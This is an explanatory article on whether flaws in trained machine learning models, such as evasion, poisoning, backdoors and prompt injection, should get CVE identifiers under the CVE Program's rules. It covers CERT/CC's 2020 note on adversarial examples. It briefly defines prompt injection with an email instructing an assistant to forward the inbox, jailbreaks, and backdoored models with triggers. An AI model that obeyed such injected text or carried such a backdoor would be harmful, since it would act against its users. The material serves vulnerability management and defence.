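# CVE identifiers and CWE weakness categories for flaws in machine learning models

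## What CVE identifiers and CWE categories record

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) are public reference systems used in computer security. CVE gives a number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability in a particular product, so that suppliers, customers and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same one. CWE catalogues the kinds of mistake that can lead to vulnerabilities, without naming products. Both systems developed around software that people write. Machine learning systems also contain a file of numerical weights produced by training, and faults in that file fit CVE and CWE less well than faults in code do.

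A CWE entry describes a type of weakness, while a CVE identifier (CVE ID) refers to a specific vulnerability. For example, a buffer overflow occurs when a program writes input past the end of the memory set aside for it, overwriting whatever is next to it. An attacker may be able to use this to crash the program or take it over. The mistake occurs in many kinds of software, so "buffer overflow" is a CWE entry. CVE-2018-10055 refers to one buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a library for building machine learning systems. A company that runs an affected version of TensorFlow on ten servers has ten instances of that vulnerability, all with the same CVE ID.

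This scale, from the instance through the vulnerable product to the category, comes from *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), by Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). The paper is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. Loosely, they write, a CWE entry describes a way someone might accidentally introduce a weakness, and a CVE ID points to a specific product version in which someone did.

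The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that ...", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CVE ID therefore presupposes a weakness, which CWE categorizes, and a product that has it, and both are open to question for trained models.

Many weaknesses never lead to a CVE ID. If an administrator sets the wrong file permissions on one server, that server is vulnerable, but the product itself is not flawed, so no CVE ID is assigned. Spring and colleagues also found the CWE specification ambiguous about faulty code that has no security impact, for instance because no input can reach it.

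### Who runs the two systems

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs both CVE and CWE. Its content team maintains CWE as a community project with working groups, including one on AI. CWE is a hierarchy with a few very general "pillars" at the top, "classes" below them, and then "bases". MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* defines bases as specific enough to suggest particular methods of detection and prevention.

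The US government has been the only funder of CVE since the program began in 1999, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. The current sponsor is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The funding nearly stopped in 2025, before what O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, calls a last-minute reprieve. In April 2026, a CISA official told a conference that the contracts were secure and that "funding has never been an issue" (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with the near loss of funding in 2025.

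MITRE shares the work of assigning CVE IDs with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign IDs and publish CVE Records within an approved scope. A CVE Record is the published entry for an ID, and it gives at least the affected product, the type of flaw, a description and a public reference. Many CNAs are suppliers, which own, develop or maintain the products. Others are research groups, national response teams or firms that run bug bounties. An organisation called a Root supervises each group of CNAs, and the CVE Board approves the rules for all of them.

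The CVE Program had 24 numbering authorities in 2016, its founders recalled in an anniversary publication. Spring and colleagues counted about 120 in 2020, and Infosecurity Magazine reported 502 at the end of March 2026.

The number of records has grown too, though less steeply. There were about 140,000 in August 2020 and 327,000 in April 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 in the whole of 2025. That puts the total at a little over 400,000. In February, FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, had forecast about 50,000 new entries for the year.

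VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for vulnerabilities with AI tools. These tools find bugs in code rather than flaws in AI models. The increase is still relevant to whether model flaws should receive CVE identifiers, because covering another class of flaw would add to the volume.

### What follows from having a CVE ID

Much of security practice is organized around CVE IDs. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST operates, requires one for every entry, and the European Union's vulnerability database also builds on them. The NVD is meant to add a severity score, a machine-readable product name and a CWE label to the records, although a blog post on Energy Central describes the score and the product name as the items most likely to be missing. The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which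 rates technical severity from 0 to 10. CVSS is defined by FIRST and has no official connection with CVE, but practitioners tend to think of a CVE ID and its score together.

Scanners also depend on CVE IDs. A typical scanner works out which software a machine is running, say version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, looks that version up and reports CVE-2017-9788. It doesn't need to examine the code or try an attack. Spring and colleagues conclude that CVE IDs drive vulnerability management more than vulnerabilities do, except among website owners, who label many of their problems by category instead. This kind of scanner is harder to use on trained models because it needs a product name and version to match, and a file of weights that someone has copied, renamed and built into an application may have neither.

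Then there are legal duties. When US government rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, Spring and colleagues explain, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD", so in practice the duty reached only vulnerabilities with CVE IDs. That was the position in 2020. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, which tells federal agencies to deal quickly with high-risk vulnerabilities and lets them put off the rest. Executive Gov lists its four criteria:

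- whether the affected system is publicly exposed
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited
- whether an attacker could fully automate the attack
- how much control a successful attacker would gain

The resulting deadlines are three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade, according to 陳 (2026), *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, on the Taiwanese news site iThome. The effects extend beyond agencies' own machines, because FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, is making corresponding rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. An agency that learns of flaws through the NVD and its scanners will not find a flaw without a CVE identifier in this queue, however serious it is.

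### Where a flaw can lie

Spring and colleagues use a second scale, with four levels, to describe how abstract the faulty thing is. It is independent of the scale that runs from instance to category.

A *configuration* flaw is in how someone has set up a sound product, such as a Linux machine on which any user can overwrite the directory of system programs. An *implementation* flaw is in the source code or executable that a supplier ships. The TensorFlow overflow is an implementation flaw, as are most of the vulnerabilities that get CVE IDs. People usually describe such a flaw by saying which versions have it.

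A *protocol* flaw lies in an agreed way of exchanging information, such as TLS, which encrypts web traffic. Every implementation of the protocol inherits the flaw. If the protocol cannot be used securely, the CVE rules call for a single number for all implementations, which also makes clear that the protocol's designers have to fix it.

An *algorithm* flaw is even more abstract. MD5 is a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, and researchers showed that two different files can have the same fingerprint. That weakness is listed as CVE-2004-2761, so there is a precedent, though a weak one, for giving CVE IDs to algorithms. As of 2020, Spring and colleagues thought the practical attacks on MD5 in 2008 were probably the last algorithm-level vulnerability that practitioners had needed to handle.

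### The parts of a machine learning system

Suppose a bank wants to read the amounts on handwritten cheques by machine. It collects training data, which is a large number of cheque images labelled with the correct amounts. A training algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the amounts they produce with the correct ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained model is the final file of weights. The bank builds an application around the model that photographs a cheque, passes the image to the model and pays out the amount the model returns. A library such as TensorFlow supplies the code for the arithmetic in both training and use.

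An overflow in that library is a security problem for the bank, but it fits easily into CVE and CWE. The library has a supplier and version numbers, the mistake is a familiar kind with its own CWE entry, and a code change removes it regardless of what the model has learned about cheques. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses common to most kinds of software.

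Now suppose that the code is correct but the model misreads certain cheques in a way that a thief can exploit. Security teams distinguish a fix, which removes a vulnerability, from a mitigation, which makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. The bank can mitigate the problem by sending large cheques to a human clerk. To fix it, the bank has to retrain, alter or replace the model, because the fault is in the weights, which is what "model flaw" means here. This is more awkward than patching code, since retraining can also change how the model handles cheques unrelated to the fault.

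The usual terms for such flaws describe attacks. *Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, as when a forger adds a few faint strokes to a cheque so that the model reads a 1 as a 7 but a person still reads a 1. The altered cheque is an *adversarial example*. *Poisoning* is tampering with the training data. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and an attacker can plant one by poisoning or by editing the weights. A backdoored cheque reader might work correctly except on cheques with a small star in the corner, which it reads as 9,000 whatever amount is written on them.

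*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. For example, an email might contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox. The user is normally the victim of prompt injection, but in a *jailbreak* the user is the attacker, writing a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

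CWE is a catalogue of mistakes, and none of these words names one. MITRE acknowledges that, as of version 4.20 (April 2026), it is still hard to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses.

### Three kinds of model flaw

People who say that a flaw "needs retraining" may mean any of three rather different things.

A flaw may be specific to one model. If a bank's training data happened to include no green ink, its model might misread amounts written in green, while another bank's model reads them correctly. Retraining on data that includes green ink removes the fault. This is close to an ordinary implementation bug, because the supplier shipped a faulty file and can replace it.

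A flaw may also affect a whole class of models. Image classifiers trained by the usual methods are vulnerable to evasion regardless of who trained them. Retraining them with adversarial examples added to the training data makes it harder to find inputs that fool them, but does not eliminate the vulnerability. The closest parallel is the MD5 hash algorithm, though MD5 users had more secure algorithms to switch to.

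A flaw in a model may also be a backdoor that an attacker planted. Retraining on the same poisoned data would plant the backdoor again, so the remedy is clean data or a clean copy of the model. Such a model is like a program that someone tampered with before it reached the customer.

The same flaw can be described as specific to one product or as common to many. Suppose a forged cheque fools a bank's model. The bank can add that cheque to its training data and retrain the model to read it correctly, but the forger can then look for another cheque that fools it. The flaw belongs to one product and has a fix if it is described as "this model misreads this cheque", but "this model is open to evasion" describes a flaw that nearly every model of its type shares and that can only be mitigated. Both descriptions are accurate, and a numbering authority would have to choose one.

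Supporters of assigning CVE IDs to model flaws argue that a trained model is a product like any other, and that without a CVE ID its users have no dependable way to learn that their copy is unsafe. Opponents argue that most of these flaws come from the technique or from the application around the model, so they should be described in a CWE entry. They also argue that a CVE ID with no patch would only add to the backlog.

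## The rules for assigning a CVE identifier, applied to flaws in trained models

A CVE numbering authority applies the same rules to flaws in trained models as to flaws in any other product. The current rules are version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's operational rules, in force since 25 August 2026. In them, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY a free choice. Most of the rules that apply to model flaws are recommendations or free choices, so two authorities can both follow the rules and still disagree about the same model. Rule changes don't apply to existing records, so an old record may not show what an authority would do now.

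For this example, suppose that a supplier sells the cheque-reading model to many banks. If the bank built it only for its own back office, authorities should not assign a CVE ID, because the product was never publicly available.

### Whether there is a vulnerability

A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a product, so the first question is whether a trained model is a product. The glossary for the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) defines a product as a unit of software, hardware or both, with examples that include services, components, libraries, packages and archives. Trained models are not among the examples, but a downloadable file of weights is hard to distinguish from a component or an archive. The CVE Program's superseded *CVE Counting Rules* were narrower. They allowed IDs for "any code-based entity" and for the standards behind such entities,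 although the examples did extend to file formats and data encodings. Weights are numbers rather than code, so it was easier to argue under the old wording that a model did not qualify.

The weakness is harder to locate than the product. An analyst can trace a buffer overflow to the line where the programmer forgot to check a length, but a file of weights has no such line. The second half of the definition suits model flaws better. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". For example, a bank's implicit policy is to pay the amount written on the cheque, and a forger who fools the bank's model can violate that policy. The rules leave open whether the second half is enough alone or only restates the first.

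**Security impact (4.1.2).** Authorities should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, reducing availability or otherwise breaching security policy. A cheque reader that misreads amounts at random is a bad product, but it becomes a security problem when a customer can choose the error, for instance by writing in green ink.

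Under this rule, analysts tend to focus on the application rather than the model. The same image classifier might have no security impact in a photo album but a serious one in a door lock. A model published for general use often has no security policy to violate, so an analyst who examines only the model may find nothing that qualifies for a CVE identifier.

**The supplier's judgement (4.1.1).** If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other authorities should agree, so a supplier's acknowledgement that a flaw in its model is a vulnerability nearly settles the question. There is no matching rule for a supplier that finds no vulnerability. Retraining the model doesn't count as an acknowledgement. The dispute policy of the CVE Program (2022) notes that a patch for a bug doesn't prove that the bug was a vulnerability.

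**Imperfect detection (4.1.6).** Authorities should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. For classifiers used in security products, this rule is the strongest reason not to assign an ID. Spam filters, malware scanners and the filters that screen prompts for jailbreaks all miss some of what they are meant to catch, so a spam email worded to get past a filter is ordinarily not evidence of a vulnerability.

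The rule gives two exceptions as examples, so there may be others. One is a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective", and the other is a specific vulnerability in the way a product implements the technique. A malware scanner that passes any file with one particular string added at the end would be a good candidate for the second exception, because the supplier could fix that flaw and leave only the errors that scanners ordinarily make.

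This wording is new in version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules. In versions 4.0 and 4.1.0, this was rule 4.1.7 and covered only "detection bypass attacks". It made an exception for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so", so a researcher could hold suppliers to their own claims. The new version replaces this test of what the supplier claimed with a test of how the technique works, although the revision history calls the change a clarification. The rule now also covers exploit mitigations, which is relevant to the filters that suppliers put around language models.

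The change probably makes CVE IDs for evasion harder to get. But researchers can now argue that an attack which reliably defeats every classifier of a certain type shows that the technique behind them is fundamentally ineffective. An authority that accepted this argument would be declaring nearly every such classifier vulnerable.

The rules don't define detection, so it is unclear how far 4.1.6 extends beyond security products. The cheque reader recognises amounts, not attacks, so an authority could reasonably decide that 4.1.6 doesn't apply to it and that a successful forgery is a vulnerability like any other.

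**Tampering (4.1.8).** Authorities MAY treat products modified to be malicious, such as backdoors, trojan horses and similar supply chain compromises, as vulnerabilities. If an attacker edits the cheque reader's weights and passes the result off as the original, a numbering authority can assign an ID but doesn't have to. This was rule 4.1.9 in the two earlier versions, with the same wording.

Authorities must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. A model that its author built to deceive is more like malware than a sound product that someone tampered with, though whether weights count as "code" is again an open question. Authorities also must not assign IDs to vulnerabilities that someone created deliberately for teaching or research, so a team that publishes a backdoored model as a demonstration can't get a CVE ID for it.

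**Changes over time (4.1.13).** A design that was once acceptable can become a vulnerability without anyone altering it. The examples in the rules are cryptographic algorithms that faster computers made insecure and protocols that send data unencrypted, which people used to tolerate. One of the cited cases is CVE-2004-2761, the MD5 record, which is a useful precedent for algorithm-level flaws despite its age. One could similarly argue that a classifier became vulnerable once attackers had efficient methods for finding adversarial examples. This rule also uses MAY, so it permits that decision but doesn't require it.

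**Insecure defaults (4.1.3).** Version 4.2.0 expanded the guidance on default settings, which allows some AI problems to receive a CVE ID for a setting rather than for the model itself. Authorities should treat a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, or if it causes surprising security behaviour that the documentation doesn't properly cover. An AI assistant that can send email without asking by default might qualify. The supplier could fix the problem by changing the setting, without changing the weights.

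### Who assigns the ID

Under the rules, an authority should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is public or soon will be, and the product is within the authority's scope. It should also disclose a flaw and assign it an ID if the flaw could do significant harm, or if people other than the supplier have to act or assess their own risk.

Whether others need to act depends on how the model is delivered. If the supplier runs the cheque reader as an online service, it can replace the model overnight without the banks doing anything. If the banks downloaded the weights, each bank has to replace its own copy, and will do so only if it hears about the problem. Flaws in hosted services can still get CVE IDs, and the record carries a tag showing that the product exists only as a hosted service.

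The authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, has the right of first refusal (4.2.1). For a flaw that is already public, it loses that right if it has:

- announced in advance that it will not assign
- declined within 72 hours
- failed to respond within 72 hours

A Root must then decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the Root must have another authority assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. That authority is often a numbering authority of last resort, which handles vulnerabilities outside every other authority's scope.

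According to Minutes of the CVE Board (2026) from January, the 72 hours should start only once someone has determined that there is a vulnerability, not when the first report arrives. The Board agreed that clearer documentation would help, but the text of 4.2.0, which it approved seven months later, still doesn't include this starting point. For model flaws, determining whether there is a vulnerability is the difficult part, so a supplier could deliberate for a long time before the 72 hours start.

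Version 4.2.0 changed what happens when the flaw is not yet public. Under 4.0 and 4.1.0, if the supplier refused to assign an ID, the requester always had to go through the dispute process. Now that happens only if the supplier says there is no vulnerability. If the supplier accepts that there is one but still declines to assign an ID, the requester can ask an authority of last resort for one, or assign it directly if the requester is an authority with suitable scope. A supplier that acknowledges a flaw in its model but says it doesn't assign CVE IDs for that kind of flaw can therefore no longer force a dispute.

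Many models come from suppliers that are not numbering authorities, such as individuals who upload weights to a public repository. For these models, MITRE acts as the authority of last resort in its part of the CVE hierarchy. It prefers the supplier to make the request, but will accept one from the discoverer if the supplier refuses or can't be reached. It favours vulnerabilities that it can identify with little effort and whose listing benefits the public. It counts awareness of emerging threats among those benefits, which could help an early report of a new kind of model flaw. MITRE also tends to prioritise covering more vulnerabilities over adding severity scores and CWE labels, so the record may lack both.

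Suppliers have some control over which flaws they assign identifiers to, because each authority works within a scope that its Root has approved. OpenAI (2025), for example, limits its assignment policy to technical security vulnerabilities. The rules also let a supplier list products that its scope does not cover, so it could apparently exclude its models by name. It would then have no right of first refusal for flaws in those models, and another authority could assign the identifiers.

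### Two invalid reasons for refusing

Rule 4.2.3 prohibits authorities from using the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier, and it lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. The same sentence appears in both version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, which the Board approved in May 2024 and which took effect that August, and version 4.1.0 (2025). CERT/CC's 2020 analysis of classifiers trained by gradient descent was done under version 3.0.

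The ban only stops a supplier from refusing an ID because the product is an AI model. The supplier can still refuse because the misreading has no security impact, or because the attack only bypasses imperfect detection, and either reason could rule out a large share of model flaws. The word "sole" also means that the technology can be one consideration among several.

The CVE program has been slow to issue more specific guidance. In January 2025, a working group on AI was drafting the program's position on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get IDs (CVE Board, 2025). By October, the group had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file can run code hidden inside it (CVE Board, 2025). The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. None of the changes listed for version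 4.2.0 is specific to AI.

Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning an ID whether or not a fix is available. The objection that an ID without a patch only adds to the backlog may be a fair criticism of the rules, but it isn't grounds for refusing an ID under them. The CVE glossary also counts mitigations as fixes, so an input filter in front of the cheque reader would count as one. Products that their suppliers no longer support should also get IDs, tagged as unsupported, so a model that its developer has abandoned and will never retrain is eligible on the same terms.

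If retraining removes only part of a flaw, the authority may treat what remains as a new vulnerability, and it may assign a new ID or keep the old one (4.2.8). With evasion, this choice could arise after every round of retraining.

### How many IDs to assign

The main test for counting vulnerabilities is independent fixability, meaning that two vulnerabilities should have separate IDs if someone can fix one without fixing the other (4.2.11). This works well for code, where each bug usually has its own faulty lines, but a model's weights don't divide up by flaw in the same way.

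Suppose researchers find a hundred altered cheques that the cheque reader misreads. If the supplier can fix each error separately, that suggests a hundred vulnerabilities, but if a better training method would fix most of them at once, that suggests one. When an authority is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign a single ID (4.2.12), so it would probably assign one ID for the model's susceptibility to that kind of alteration.

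Different products that are vulnerable because they share code must share an ID. If the authority can't tell whether they share it, however, the default is reversed, and it should assign separate IDs (4.2.13). Hundreds of companies might each train the same general-purpose model further on their own data, producing models whose weights started out identical but now differ. The rules don't specify whether weights count as code, or how much two sets of weights can differ and still count as shared. An authority in doubt would assign hundreds of IDs to what may be one inherited flaw, if it could find the copies.

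If a company discovers a flaw in a model it has built upon, and the model's original developer is a numbering authority, the company must notify the developer and give it the first chance to assign a CVE identifier.

Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality or specification. The answer depends on whether there is a secure way to use it:

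- If there is a secure way, each vulnerable implementation must have its own ID.
- If there is none, a single ID must cover them all.
- If the authority is unsure, each known vulnerable implementation should have its own ID.

An email assistant might be built on a language model that obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages. If a developer can use the model securely, perhaps by requiring the user to approve every outgoing email, then each assistant without that safeguard has its own vulnerability, which its developer can fix. If no precaution would be enough, the flaw belongs to the model or to the technique behind it and should get a single CVE ID.

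NVIDIA compares attacks on AI models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database through an application that doesn't sanitize its queries. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application. NVIDIA concludes that any CVE ID should go to the application around the model, and that susceptibility to adversarial examples is not a vulnerability under CVE's definition.

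The comparison is fair only to the extent that applications can protect a model as they can protect a database. If it is unclear whether they can, each application still gets its own ID under the third branch of the rule, which is the outcome NVIDIA prefers. The flaw would get a single ID only if there were a confident finding that no secure use exists.

### Doubtful cases and the content of the record

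The rules explicitly leave to judgement several of the points that are hardest to settle for models, including what counts as sufficient evidence, how to interpret "independently fixable" and whether something violates an implicit security policy. Authorities should consult their peers, the Roots and people who know the vulnerability when a decision is unusual.

If an authority has made a reasonable effort and still can't decide whether to assign an ID, it should "err on the side of assignment" (4.4.3). The stated purpose is to let people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue, even if it turns out not to be strictly a vulnerability. This is the most helpful rule for anyone who wants an ID for a model flaw, because many of the earlier steps end in doubt. It doesn't apply when an authority is confident that it shouldn't assign an ID. If a consensus later forms about such an issue,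 the CVE Program must consider whether to revise its rules.

The published record must identify the affected product by details such as the supplier, product name, versions and dates. Dates could help identify the affected product when the supplier of a hosted model updates its weights without announcing a new version.

The record must also state the type or cause of the vulnerability, and should use CWE to do so (5.1.7). Since CWE is only recommended, an authority that finds no suitable entry for a model flaw can describe the type in its own words. The flaw can still receive an ID, but the record is less useful without a CWE entry.

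Under a temporary exemption added in version 4.2.0, an authority that can't determine the type or cause at the time of publication may say so, as long as it supplies the information when it can. This might suit cases where a model is clearly misbehaving but no one yet knows whether the cause is tampering, bad training data or the ordinary limits of the method.

### How disputes are settled

Anyone may dispute a decision that something is or isn't a vulnerability, the assignment of an ID, or the content of a record. Under the 2022 dispute policy, the disputing party sends its reasons to the responsible numbering authority, which has three business days to acknowledge them and then five to decide. The authority can take longer, but if the extension exceeds 15 business days, either side can take the dispute to the Root.

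A party that disputes the outcome can appeal to the Root and then to the Top-Level Root, the highest organisation in that part of the hierarchy. MITRE and CISA are both Top-Level Roots. The last appeal is to the Council of Roots, on which the Top-Level Roots sit. The Council chooses which cases to hear, and its decisions are final.

In one of the policy's examples, which fits model flaws closely, a researcher reports a vulnerability, the supplier says the technology is behaving as intended, and there isn't enough information to prove either right. The record can then stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. An authority of last resort can also publish a record with the tag from the start. It must first confer with the supplier if the supplier is a numbering authority, but it doesn't need the supplier's consent.

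The Board's January 2026 minutes describe a dispute of this kind, without naming the parties or the product. A supplier that was a numbering authority did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. A second authority disputed this on the researcher's behalf and took the case to MITRE, a Top-Level Root. The second authority eventually published the record, so a supplier's refusal makes assignment harder but does not rule it out.

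After a valid dispute, MITRE can also assign an ID for a product in another authority's scope. MITRE says this is common with suppliers that assign IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. Such requests get no priority over others in the queue.

Disagreements over who should decide may become more frequent. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* says that scopes increasingly overlap because so many numbering authorities have been recruited. The Board considers the current way of coordinating disputes, largely by email between organisations, inefficient and hard to scale.

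Some records remain disputed indefinitely, and in October 2025 the Board discussed what to do about them. One suggestion was to have a group with a range of perspectives make the final decision. Others preferred to keep both views on the record and let users of the record decide how to respond in their own circumstances. The second approach has some merit for model flaws, because whether a misreading matters depends heavily on what the user has connected the model to.

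## The 2020 CERT/CC note on classifiers trained by gradient descent

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about a flaw shared by nearly all neural networks that sort inputs into classes. An attacker who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained by gradient descent can make it return a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. CERT/CC's notes usually describe a vulnerability that has a CVE ID. This one has none, although CERT/CC is a numbering authority and could have assigned one. Later that year, three of the note's four authors and April Galyardt discussed in the NSPW paper whether CERT/CC should have done so.

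### How the attack works

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These slopes together are the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

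An attacker can use the same calculation to change the input while keeping the weights fixed. For example, a forger with a copy of the bank's cheque-reading model can calculate, for each pixel, whether darkening it slightly would make the answer "7" more likely. After enough small changes, the model reads a 1 as a 7.

A simplified model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose the cheque reader multiplies the darkness of each of 10,000 pixels (from 0 to 1) by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means 7 and a total below zero means 1. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one cheque has a total of −0.6, so the model correctly reads a 1. The forger darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01, a difference a person would hardly see. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the total, but there are 10,000 of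 them, so the total rises by 1, from −0.6 to 0.4, and the model reads a 7.

CERT/CC defines the flaw formally for a network f, an input x and its correct label y. The goal of training is to find the weights θ that minimise the average loss L(f(θ, x), y). Finding the best weights is often computationally intractable, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent to find weights that are good enough. This method estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. CERT/CC claims that, for the resulting network, an attacker can find an input x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary ε" but gets an arbitrarily different label.

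The definition sets no conditions on the task, the training data or the design of the network, so the note covers every neural network classifier trained by gradient descent. Read literally, the definition is too strong, because the scores inside an ordinary network change continuously with its input. A small enough change to the input therefore doesn't alter the label unless the input is exactly on the border between two labels. The practical claim is that the change needed to alter the label is often too small for people to notice.

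The definition may also be too narrow. Han (2017) used two sets of handwritten digits and one of emails to test the attack on support vector machines, an older type of classifier that engineers usually train without gradient descent. Han concluded that these classifiers could be significantly more robust with a less smooth kernel, the function they use to compare inputs. The simplified cheque reader would also be vulnerable however its weights were chosen. This suggests that the fault is in what the models have learned rather than in gradient descent, in which case the note may list the wrong product.

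The attacker doesn't always need a copy of the model. According to CERT/CC, information about the training data, the model or its results can be enough, and the known attacks took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. The note gives three examples of the impact:

- An attacker who supplies an audio clip can choose what a speech recogniser transcribes.
- An attacker wearing specially made glasses can choose whom a facial recognition system identifies.
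- Stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes on a closed course in March 2019, and researchers achieved similar effects with projected images in January 2020.

CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee safety, together with testing against known attacks. It also recommended defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection around the model. Defences that only preprocess the input or hide the gradient fail once the attacker knows about them.

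CERT/CC doesn't explain in the note why there is no CVE ID. It says only that it did not notify or list any vendors because the advisory is generic. The missing ID doesn't necessarily mean that anyone decided against assigning one. CERT/CC's *MD5 vulnerable to collision attacks* (2008) also lists "CVE IDs: None". MITRE published an ID for that flaw five days later, but CERT/CC did not add it when it later revised the note.

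### The argument under version 3.0 of the rules

The note was subject to version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), which had taken effect two weeks earlier. These rules gave authorities more freedom than the current ones do, and stated that the program "does not adhere to a strict definition of a vulnerability". Spring and colleagues applied the rules to VU#425163 one at a time.

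Under rule 7.1.1, an issue is a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, but nobody owns gradient descent. The basic stochastic method for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s. The researchers who published it are the closest thing to a supplier, though they have no duty to maintain it. Spring and colleagues didn't consider this a serious obstacle, because people also find vulnerabilities in abandoned software.

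Rule 7.1.2 recommends treating an issue as a vulnerability if it violates the product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could be such a policy. For example, a bank might accept that its cheque reader misreads one cheque in 1,000. That rate holds for the cheques people normally write, but a forger who submits only altered cheques could get most of them misread. However, the error rate is the bank's policy, and gradient descent has no acceptable error rate until someone applies it to a task, so it is hard to say which policy of gradient descent the forger has violated.

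Rule 7.1.3 allows an authority to accept any newly reported vulnerability with a negative impact. An attack would have no security impact on some systems trained by gradient descent, but it probably would on others. Spring and colleagues considered 7.1.2 and 7.1.3, combined with the authority's discretion, the best arguments for calling the flaw a vulnerability, though neither rule required that conclusion.

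The rule on shared code doesn't help decide how many IDs to assign, because two programs can implement the same algorithm without sharing code. Rule 7.2.5 covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality. Like today's rule 4.2.14, it calls for separate IDs if there is a secure way to use that functionality or if the authority is unsure, and a single ID if there is no secure way.

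Spring and colleagues compare gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the standard way for computers to handle fractions. This arithmetic has known rounding and precision problems, but programmers can avoid them by following published coding rules. When they don't, the flaw is in their product. For example, NVD's CVE-2006-6499 describes a function in Firefox, Thunderbird and SeaMonkey that overwrote memory when floating-point precision was reduced, and lists the versions in which Mozilla had fixed it. No equivalent rules existed for training a model securely by gradient descent. Spring and colleagues therefore conclude that the second branch, which requires a single ID for the algorithm, is the most relevant.

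This step is the most open to challenge. CERT/CC recommends adversarial training "if a model must be exposed to adversarial input", which implies that some models need not be exposed. For example, a factory might train a model to predict when its machines will wear out, using only readings from its own sensors. If keeping attackers away from the inputs counts as secure use, the first branch applies and each exposed product should get its own ID. Spring and colleagues acknowledge that it may be possible to use a vulnerable algorithm without exposing all of its vulnerabilities, and call this an area of active research. An authority that was also unsure would follow the third branch, which also leads to separate IDs.

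A reasonable reply is that isolation is a mitigation, not a secure way of using the method. Security teams are told to keep SMB, a file-sharing protocol, off the public internet, but doing so doesn't fix the flaws in SMB. On this view a single ID is correct, because in 2020 there was no known secure way to use a model that has to accept input from strangers.

The remaining assignment rules cause little difficulty. The flaw was public, gradient descent is available to everyone, customers control many of the systems that use it, and the flaw fell within CERT/CC's scope as a coordinator. Spring and colleagues conclude that the flaw seems to deserve a CVE ID under the rules.

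However, they overstate rule 7.4.8, reading it as requiring authorities to consider only the listed factors. The CVE Program wrote that authorities SHOULD NOT consider others, which is a recommendation. The introduction to that group of rules also says that an ID should not be assigned if it wouldn't help people communicate about a vulnerability. An opponent could argue that an ID covering almost every neural network would not be useful for this.

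Spring and colleagues also don't check whether the flaw would meet the requirements for a published entry. Rule 8.1 required the name of an affected product and the affected or fixed versions, and gradient descent has no versions. Applied strictly, the rule could have prevented publication even after an authority had decided to assign an ID. But the CVE Program had already published entries for algorithms without including this information.

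### The precedents: MD5 and SHA-1

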